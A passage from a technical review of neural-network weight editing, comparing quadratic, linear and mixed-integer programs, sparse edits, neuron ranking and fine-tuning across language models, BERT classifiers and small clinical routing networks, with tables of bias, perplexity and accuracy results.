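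If the matrix stays shared, editing it changes the vectors for the words in the prompt, which changes h, so the gap is no longer linear in the edited weights. Suppose a single number w is both a token's input vector and its output weight, and the network passes the input through unchanged. The score is then w², which is 4 at w = 2. A program that holds h at 2 calculates that raising w by 0.5 will bring the score to 5, but the real score becomes 2.5², or 6.25. In a full-sized network, the calculated score could be too high or too low, and a constraint that the solver satisfied might fail in the edited model.

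Giving the output its own copy of the matrix before editing makes the constraints exactly linear again, but it adds 311 million weights to Qwen2.5-3B, about 10%. Hsu and colleagues do not mention the shared matrix or say whether they made a copy. If they did not, the certificates describe hidden states that the edited models no longer produce. The accept-or-undo test would still be valid, because it runs the edited model.

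### Results on five models

FORGE can also use a version of AlphaEdit instead of the QP. It finds the position and the acceptable token in the same way, then changes feed-forward layers in the middle of the network so that the model favors that token. A projection computed from neutral text protects other behavior. Suresh and Hariharan had found that AlphaEdit could insert facts into three of the five models. FORGE makes only a few dozen edits, far fewer than the number at which AlphaEdit broke down.

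Hsu and colleagues compared both methods with LoRA on the output matrix and with fine-tuning of all layers. Both kinds of fine-tuning trained the model to make its own toxic continuations less likely while still predicting neutral text well. The test used 1,886 other prompts describing people by gender or sex. The researchers measured bias by averaging the toxicity scores for each group and adding up the groups' distances from the overall average. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary language.

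| Model | QP: bias cut, perplexity rise | Projection: bias cut, perplexity rise | LoRA: bias cut, perplexity rise | Full fine-tuning: bias cut, perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3%, 7.4% | 94.1%, 3.1% | 76.8%, 26.5% | 92.3%, 407% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0%, 6.9% | 77.5%, 0.4% | 58.1%, 108% | 84.4%, 8,188% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.9%, 6.3% | 77.8%, 0.1% | 56.8%, 20.6% | 87.8%, 3,110% |
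| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.0%, 20.4% | 99.5%, 20.0% | −7.3%, 69.4% | 94.3%, 7,438% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4%, 11.9% | 98.7%, 10.5% | 20.7%, 188% | 96.9%, 29,620% |

The QP provides certificates, but it performed somewhat worse overall than the projection method. The projection method cut bias more on GPT-2 and both Llama models, and it raised perplexity less on all five models. The QP was clearly better at cutting bias only on Qwen2.5-3B.

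To explain the difference, Hsu and colleagues switched off one feed-forward network at a time and measured how far toxicity fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer with the largest effect was 67% of the way through the model, at the edge of the range the projection method edits. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was over 90% of the way through, close to the output matrix. This pattern is consistent with the difference, but they report it for only two models.

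Fully fine-tuned models with perplexities dozens of times higher can hardly write at all, so their low bias scores mean little. When the researchers stopped full fine-tuning of GPT-2 as soon as perplexity passed 1.2 times its original value, bias fell by 82.6% and perplexity rose by 22.9%. Fine-tuning with this limit reduced bias more than the QP did, but raised perplexity about three times as much. The projection method still did better on both measures. The researchers did not repeat this check on the other four models, for which the table shows fine-tuning without this limit.

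### One toxicity score and a few dozen prompts

The bias measure depends on the overall level of toxicity. If three groups average 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their bias is 0.2. Halving every group's toxicity also halves the bias, although the third group still gets three times as much as the first. The QP cut average toxicity by 71% to 90%, close to its cuts in bias. Relative to average toxicity, bias fell slightly on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B and rose on the other three models. So the QP mostly made the models less toxic for all groups. By contrast, the projection method brought the groups much closer together on the two Llama models.

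FORGE also relies on automatic toxicity scores at every stage, using them to locate the fault, sort the alternatives, decide whether to keep an edit, and measure the final result. If the scoring program misses a veiled insult, FORGE may choose that insult as the acceptable alternative, and the evaluation will count it as a success. If the program marks a harmless sentence about some group as toxic, FORGE will train the model to avoid such sentences. Human ratings or scores from a separately built program could show how often these errors happen, but the reported results include neither.

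Hsu and colleagues picked three repair prompts per group, or six for groups with especially toxic continuations, for a total of 42 for GPT-2. Only nine of those needed an edit, according to their count of accepted and undone edits, but they report in their appendix that 36 to 40 prompts per model took part in the repair. The higher figure may include texts that FORGE examined but did not edit.

If the figure of nine is right, 16 small edits lowered average toxicity on 1,886 other prompts by 71%. Either the faults that FORGE corrects must then have a lot in common, or the edits must affect text well beyond the positions that triggered them. Either explanation would help explain why a few prompts are enough. If the edits do have such wide effects, they can also change harmless text far from any preservation constraint, and the 7% rise in perplexity suggests that they changed some.

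Hsu and colleagues also repeated the GPT-2 test with from one to all 42 prompts. With the QP, each added prompt either lowered bias or left it unchanged. The projection method gave one bad result with very few prompts, then settled. LoRA's results fluctuated throughout and had not settled at 42. An engineer with only the first few complaints about a model would have reason to prefer either editing method to LoRA, though this comparison covers one small model and one kind of bias.

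## How many weights to edit: performance and computing time

FORGE edits Qwen2.5-3B by solving for 8,192 unknowns, but the solution can change all 311 million weights of the output matrix. Whether that is a small edit depends on what one counts. Papers on editing mix three counts: the weights the optimizer may change (free weights), the variables the solver finds values for (decision variables), and the weights that actually change.

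These are easily confused, as WARP shows. Its solver finds only B, one of the two factors of the edit UB, so WARP has 2 × 768 = 1,536 decision variables. Hsu and colleagues report 3,072 for both WARP and LoRA, but that count is right only for LoRA, which trains both factors of its edit, with 1,536 numbers in each. They wanted to give both methods equal freedom, so that any difference in results would come from using a solver instead of gradient descent. But in a single pass, LoRA has more freedom. Over several passes, WARP can switch to new directions, so the two are hard to compare by counting variables.

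A low-rank edit with only 1,536 or 3,072 unknowns can change all 589,824 weights in the layer, so it isn't sparse.

### One, two or three weights

The last-layer example from the first section is small enough to show what each additional weight is worth. The edit has to raise input A's score by 0.6 and may raise input B's by at most 0.1:

d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 0.6 and d₂ + d₃ ≤ 0.1.

If the engineer lets only one weight change, it must be the first. Raising the second weight by 0.3 would correct A but also raise B by 0.3, and the third weight has no effect on A. If two weights may change, the best pair is the second and third.

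The table gives the smallest L2 edit for each number of weights changed. It also includes two inputs that the engineer did not list. Input P reaches the last layer as (0, 0, 1), and the correct answer for it is yes. Input Q reaches the last layer as (1, 3, 4), and the correct answer is no.

| Weights changed | Edit | Squared L2 size | L1 size | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
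| 1 | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3, −0.2) | 0.13 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | (0.167, 0.217, −0.117) | 0.088 | 0.5 | −0.017 | −0.05 |

Freeing another weight can never make the best objective value worse, because the solver can always leave that weight unchanged. Freeing one can also make an infeasible program feasible. For example, editing the second and third weights together can satisfy both constraints, but editing either one alone cannot.

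This does not cover inputs that are not on the list. The one-weight edit does not affect P, but it makes the network get Q wrong because it greatly changes a weight that Q uses. With the two-weight and three-weight edits, the network still gets Q right but gets P wrong, because P depends entirely on the third weight. Freeing more weights makes the edit smaller but spreads it over more of the network, and which effect matters more depends on the inputs the network will receive.

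### Choosing the weights

The best pair does not include the first weight, even though that is the best single weight to edit. A method that keeps the best single weight and then adds the most helpful second one would end with (0.4, 0.1, 0), whose squared size is 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the best pair. Being sure of the best k weights may require comparing whole sets, and the number of sets grows very fast. There are about 13 million ways to choose 3 weights out of 433, and about 150 billion ways to choose 10 nodes out of 64.

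A solver can search the sets with 0/1 unknowns. Each weight gets an unknown zᵢ and the constraint

−Mzᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ,

where M is the largest change allowed. If zᵢ is 0, the weight stays fixed. Limiting the sum of the zᵢ to k then limits the number of changed weights. This turns even the last-layer QP into a mixed-integer program, with one 0/1 unknown for every free weight.

The L1 size is the usual substitute for the number of changed weights. If zᵢ may take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only 0 or 1, its smallest possible value is |dᵢ|/M, so the limit of k on the sum of the zᵢ becomes a limit of kM on the L1 size. The program then needs no 0/1 unknowns. The resulting edit is often sparse. If a linear program for the smallest L1 edit has a solution, it has one that changes no more weights than there are constraints.

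But the edit with the least L1 size need not be the sparsest. In the example the least L1 size is 0.5, and the one-weight edit has an L1 size of 0.6, so an L1 solver won't return it. The two-weight edits (0.4, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.3, −0.2) both have an L1 size of 0.5. Every mixture of them has the same L1 size, including the three-weight edit in the table, so an L1 solver could return that edit instead of one that changes only two weights.

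Finding the sparsest solution of a system of linear inequalities is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an exact algorithm that is fast in every case, even when the edit changes only the last layer and has to work only on listed inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers the harder question of whether changing at most k parameters, anywhere in the network, can make every input in a region satisfy a rule. If the new values must come from a finite grid, as they do in a computer's memory, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems that ask whether some choice exists for which there is no counterexample. Because unknown parameters in successive layers multiply each other, the paper places the version where parameters can be any real numbers in ∃∀ℝ, a class that contains Σ₂ᴾ and is probably larger.

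Both results are upper bounds, meaning that the problem is no harder than the hardest ones in its class. The claim that it is equally hard is only a conjecture in the paper. Setting k to zero gives a weaker lower bound, because the problem then reduces to checking whether the present network already obeys the rule. This is ordinary verification, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

### Solving time for a convex program

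A convex QP with the L2 objective doesn't necessarily take longer to solve when more weights are free to change. As the first section showed, the solver can work with one multiplier per constraint instead of one unknown per weight. WARP's largest standard test has 908 texts, so its program would have 908 multipliers even if all 589,824 weights could change independently.

Setting up that program is also cheap. For each text, let v be the vector that enters the edited layer and q the vector s ∗ (w_y − w_c), which gives the effect of each of the layer's sums on the logit gap. The constraint vector for the full matrix is the table of all products of an entry of q and an entry of v. To find the multipliers, the solver needs only the dot products of these tables, and for texts i and j that is

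(qᵢ · qⱼ)(vᵢ · vⱼ).

Two dot products between vectors of 768 numbers replace one between vectors of 589,824 numbers. The slack makes little difference, since it only sets an upper limit on the multipliers of the texts to be corrected.

Hsu and colleagues solved for B directly, so the number of unknowns in their program grew with the rank. They tried four ranks. Each cell of the table lists accuracy on unseen attacks, accuracy on clean texts, and time in seconds.

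| Rank | Unknowns in B | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, BERT | RTE, DistilBERT | RTE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 68.0%, 91.8%, 34 | 61.7%, 95.1%, 68 | 43.4%, 83.2%, 5 | infeasible |
| 2 | 1,536 | 69.0%, 91.4%, 33 | 64.7%, 92.7%, 77 | 44.1%, 83.8%, 9 | 47.9%, 86.2%, 15 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 68.1%, 92.0%, 160 | 59.2%, 94.0%, 108 | 44.7%, 76.2%, 7 | 50.3%, 88.6%, 23 |
| 32 | 24,576 | 68.7%, 92.1%, 989 | 60.6%, 93.9%, 535 | 45.9%, 80.8%, 122 | 49.1%, 88.2%, 178 |

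Rank 32 took 7 to 30 times as long as rank 2 and did not consistently improve the scores. On SST-2, DistilBERT's scores hardly changed, while BERT did worse on attacked texts and better on clean ones. On RTE, BERT scored best at rank 8 by both measures, although Hsu and colleagues write that it peaks at rank 2. The RTE test has only 222 attacked texts, so a difference of two or three points amounts to about half a dozen texts.

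They attribute BERT's weaker results at higher ranks to the extra directions, which they think make the linear approximation less accurate. If so, the loop should need more passes at higher ranks, but on BERT it needed four at ranks 8 and 32, compared with six at rank 2.

Rank 1 was too low for BERT on RTE. The program had no solution, and the weights left at the end of the run gave 1.2% accuracy on clean texts and 58.6% on attacks. The failed run evidently came close to swapping the network's two labels, which would have changed its accuracy on attacks from the original 42.8% to 57.2%.

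### Solving time with 0/1 unknowns

In the mixed-integer program of Majd and colleagues, the 0/1 unknowns that set each ReLU on or off take up most of the computing time. Fixing the weights that lead into a node removes some of these unknowns, because the node's sum is then known for every sample, and so is whether its ReLU is on. With 150 samples and a layer of 64 nodes, the edited layer needs 9,600 such unknowns, or 1,500 if only 10 of the nodes may change. The ReLUs in later layers still need their own unknowns.

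The prosthesis paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, compares editing a whole layer with editing only selected nodes. Editing the whole layer of 64 nodes took 6 hours and reduced the objective, which is mainly the squared error, to 40.29. Editing 10 selected nodes took 30 minutes and reached 42.99, about 7% worse.

The 30 minutes in this comparison do not include the time spent selecting the nodes, which the team did by solving the program for the whole layer with an added L1 penalty on the weight changes. Restricting the edit to selected nodes therefore saves time only if an engineer can choose them faster or use the same ones for several edits.

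Choosing nodes at random takes little computation but is unreliable. The team drew random sets of nodes 35 times and gave the solver 30 minutes for each, and some of the sets had no feasible edit. The same thing happened in the two-input example, where changing the second weight alone could not satisfy both constraints. So an edit of the whole layer may still exist when the partial program is infeasible. The team suggested that later work borrow methods from pruning, which removes the weights a network needs least.

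### Ranking neurons by suspicion

Software engineers have long had a quick way to choose where to look for a fault, which is to run many tests and rank each line of code by how much more often it runs in failing tests than in passing ones. *QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to neurons in networks that had lost accuracy through quantization, which stores weights as small integers (8-bit in this case) to save memory and time.

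For every image in the repair set, they compared the quantized network with the original. An image counts as a failing test if the two networks give it different labels, and a neuron counts as active if its ReLU is on in one network and off in the other. Suppose a neuron is active in 80% of failing tests and 20% of passing ones. Tarantula, one of the seven ranking formulas they tried, gives the neuron a suspicion of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

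A solver then takes the most suspicious neurons one by one. For each, it finds the smallest change to the incoming weights, measured by the L-infinity norm, that gives the neuron the same on/off state as in the original network. The problem as printed is a linear program, although Song and colleagues call it a mixed-integer one.

The table shows accuracy on held-out images, and the random column is an average over ten draws. Song and colleagues edited one layer at a time.

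| Layer edited | Before | Neurons edited | Highest-ranked | Random | All neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, second-to-last | 66.20% | 5 | 66.36% | 64.74% | 57.00% |
| | | 10 | 62.35% | 38.90% | |
| VGGNet, third-to-last | 78.57% | 1 | 78.83% | 78.13% | 78.60% |
| | | 100 | 78.66% | 78.38% | |
| ResNet-18, last | 79.16% | 5 | 79.20% | 78.92% | 78.17% |
| MobileNetV2, last | 65.86% | 10 | 70.77% | 70.75% | 68.98% |
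| | | 100 | 70.00% | 70.46% | |

In all four layers, editing a few well-chosen neurons gave better accuracy than editing all of them. Each neuron's changes are computed by a separate quadratic program that doesn't account for the other neurons or the final label, so the side effects accumulate. More free weights are guaranteed not to worsen the optimum only when one program computes all the changes together.

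Ranking mattered a great deal in the small network, where choosing ten neurons at random cut accuracy to 38.9%. It made almost no difference on MobileNetV2, the only network with much accuracy to recover. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward ranking, because Song and colleagues compare the average random draw with the best of seven formulas for each layer, apparently judged on the same images.

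Editing fewer neurons saves time. For one VGGNet layer of 512 neurons, the solver took 9 hours, an average of about a minute per neuron. It finished three quarters of the neurons within five minutes each and found no solution for 9% of the neurons.

### Solve, restrict, solve again

Several studies from late 2026 compare ways of choosing which weights to edit to fix one fault in one model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that reasons in writing before it answers, tends to repeat the same few phrases until it reaches its length limit. A team at MIT had GPT-6 Astra read the model's weights and write a correction, which changed 131,072 weights in two layers and stopped many of the loops. According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a linear program by Barry found a comparable edit that changed far fewer weights.

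Fischetti (2026), in *Just sort it! A note on the LP behind rank-one anti-loop edits*, describes the program. It edits the second matrix of a feed-forward network, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, by adding a column u times a row v. The column is a direction computed beforehand by comparing looping text with productive text. The solver chooses v, which has one entry for each of the layer's 3,584 neurons. If h holds the neurons' values at some token, the edit pushes the layer's output by v·h along u. The program minimizes the L1 size of v plus a price for slack, and asks for two things:

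- At 4,000 looping tokens, v·h must be at most −δ, a push away from the loop.
- At 8,000 productive tokens, v·h must stay within ε of zero.

After the first solve, between 6 and 189 entries of v are nonzero. The method keeps the eight neurons whose contribution to the push varies most and solves again for those alone. The second solve is necessary because the first solve computed the kept entries to work alongside the dropped ones.

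Keeping only the largest changes from an L1 solve can make the problem infeasible. In the two-input example, if the solver returns (0, 0.3, −0.2) and the engineer keeps only the largest change, only the second weight can be edited. No edit to that weight alone is feasible, although an edit to the first weight alone would be. The anti-loop program stays feasible under such a restriction because it has slack, but it misses some of its targets.

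The edited matrix has about 3.7 million weights, and v has 3,584 entries. Each neuron feeds 1,024 weights, so editing eight neurons per layer changes at most 8,192 weights in each layer and 16,384 across the two layers. This is an eighth of the number GPT-6 Astra rewrote.

### Replacing the program with a sort

Fischetti noticed that the solution violated the intended constraints. In one layer it pushed looping tokens by −0.79 on average and productive tokens by −0.70, when the push on productive tokens should have been near zero. The solver had used slack, despite the penalty for it, and produced a nearly constant push.

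If a constant push is enough, a simpler way to build one is to compute the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's value, pick the eight neurons whose standard deviation is smallest relative to the mean, and give each an equal share of the push. This takes one pass over the data and a sort.

On 1,000 mathematics problems, the unedited model got 9.5% right, the linear program's edit 67.4%, and the sorted edit 67.0%. Fischetti had said beforehand that he would accept a loss of up to 5 points. Over three further rounds of sampling, the sorted edit was 0.6 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 points behind to 0.8 ahead. These sorted edits used the push strength from the linear program's solution. When the strength was set without that solution, the gap was 0.8 points.

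The sorted edit is a much worse solution to the program than the solver's edit. In one layer, it met the requirement on 76% of looping tokens, compared with 91% for the solver's edit, and its slack was about five times as large. Accuracy was nearly the same with either edit, so the constraints must have measured something other than what stops the loops. The sort also saved little computing time, since the solver needed only 3 to 11 seconds per layer on a graphics processor. The result covers one model and one computed direction u, and it is not evidence that a sort could replace a program whose constraints specify exactly what the outputs must be.

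### When the choice of weights matters

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradient descent to address the same fault. He computed how strongly the training error changes with each weight, summed this over many examples, and trained only the weights with the largest totals. As a control, he trained the same number of weights, chosen at random. The unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens.

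| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Which weights are chosen determines whether an edit of 1,398 weights works at all, but hardly matters for an edit of 139,750, even though that is only 0.016% of the model. When answers could run to 32,768 tokens, the edits of 1,398 and 139,750 chosen weights scored 45.7% and 45.6%, respectively.

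Selecting weights by gradient had led to the same kind of target as Fischetti's sort, though in other layers. Of the 1,398 weights, 888 belong to four channels whose values hardly vary. Syed explains that the model's layers have no biases, so the easiest way to add a constant is to change weights that multiply an almost constant number.

He also tested parts of the edit separately. The 888 weights alone let the model finish about 60 of the 500 answers, and the other 510 alone about 65. Together they let it finish about 340. Scoring each weight in isolation cannot reveal a joint effect like this one. The second and third weights in the two-input example show the same effect on a small scale.

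That may be why ranking all the weights in a single pass sometimes fails badly. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes a task in which an editor must transfer mathematical skill from one version of a model to another while changing under 1% of the weights. Choosing the weights by a one-pass importance score earned 5.13 points, while two language models that searched in many steps earned 44.90 and 42.30.

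### Putting the count into a quadratic objective

Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, made the number of changed weights part of the objective. For an edit D of the same two layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, they minimize

γ·(push along the loop direction) + (disturbance of productive tokens) + λ·(number of changed weights).

The push is linear in D. The disturbance is the average squared change in the layer's output on productive text, so it is quadratic, like the objective in ROME. Raising λ increases the penalty on each changed weight, and the method doubles λ until the edit fits a chosen budget.

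Without the last term the minimum has a formula. Let u be the direction of the push, m the average input to the layer on looping tokens, and C the table of average products of its inputs on productive ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D = −(γ/2) u (C⁻¹m)ᵀ,

a column times a row, as in ROME. This edit changed 96% of the weights in both matrices. The sparse edit changed 112,630, about one sixty-second as many, and reached similar accuracy on practice problems.

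To handle the count, Salloum and Ali allow each weight only a few moves, such as doubling it, halving it or reversing its sign. They pick one move for each candidate weight in advance, so the only unknown is a 0/1 choice of whether to make it. The objective contains no products between different rows of D, so the program splits exactly into 1,024 separate problems per layer, and a graphics processor works on all of them at once. Without the split, a program of this kind would normally be impractical for two layers with millions of weights. Constraints on the model's final scores would link the rows and prevent the split.

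The procedure took 31 minutes, including 22 minutes to run the model. The edited model scored 54.6% on MATH-500, and GPT-6 Astra's edit scored 51.7% in the same evaluation, but Salloum and Ali took their layers and push strength from that edit. Their solver, simulated annealing, searches at random and gradually settles on an answer, so there is no proof that its answer is the best. A different solver changed 108,327 weights and scored 55.1%. The eight-neuron edits of the same layers change about a seventh as many weights, which suggests that neither result is close to the minimum number of weights.

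### Few changes, very large weights

When fewer weights are edited, each has to change by more to make the same correction. For example, raising input A's score by 0.6 using only the first weight requires changing that weight by 0.6, because A's first hidden value is 1. If that value were 0.001, the weight would have to change by 600.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied networks that route requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans to either automated planning or a physicist. A request needs a physicist if any of four rules applies. They trained 18 networks of 433 parameters with planted flaws, such as ignoring one rule, and asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to find each flaw from the weights and correct it with as few changes as possible. They used no solver, so the results show what very sparse edits can look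 like, not what a quadratic program would return.

The language model corrected 16 of the 18 networks, changing a median of 3 parameters. Fourteen of these edits broke none of the roughly 417,000 previously correct test decisions. Where a network applied a threshold 3 gray too late (the gray is the unit of radiation dose), a modest shift in the biases of one to three neurons was enough. But where a network did not apply a rule at all, many of the edits added a new detector for the rule to existing neurons, with weights as large as 20 million.

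Those edits worked in ordinary arithmetic. Nusrat and Nusrat then ran the networks with 16-bit numbers, which many systems use for speed. The most common 16-bit format cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed. In most cases the score overflowed and became undefined, and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. One edit with weights of 50,000 still ran, but its accuracy fell to 78.5%.

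Changing only a few weights does not require large changes, as the shifted thresholds show. A cap on the largest change would have ruled out the dangerous edits, and an L2 objective would have avoided them if smaller edits worked. Salloum and Ali limit their changes, which can multiply a weight by at most four and never raise it above the power-of-two range of the largest weight in its group of 64.

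Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labeled requests was faster, correcting all 18 networks in about 3 seconds each, including the two that the language model had failed to correct. It broke a median of 3 correct decisions per network and changed at least 432 of the 433 parameters. Labeling took no extra work here because the four rules supply the labels, and the training data included the cases that each flawed network got wrong.

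Gradient descent did not find the sparse edits. In an earlier set of networks, Nusrat and Nusrat used it to train only the neurons that the language model had edited. Most of those neurons were almost never on, and a ReLU that is off passes back no gradient, so training them achieved nothing. Training an equally small group of active neurons caught at most 78% of the missed cases and broke other decisions.

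Fine-tuning all of a network this small takes seconds, so computing time is no reason to prefer a sparse edit. Nusrat and Nusrat prefer one because a physicist can read and check three changed parameters. They would still test the edited network against the protocol, in the arithmetic it will run in, and recommission it before use.
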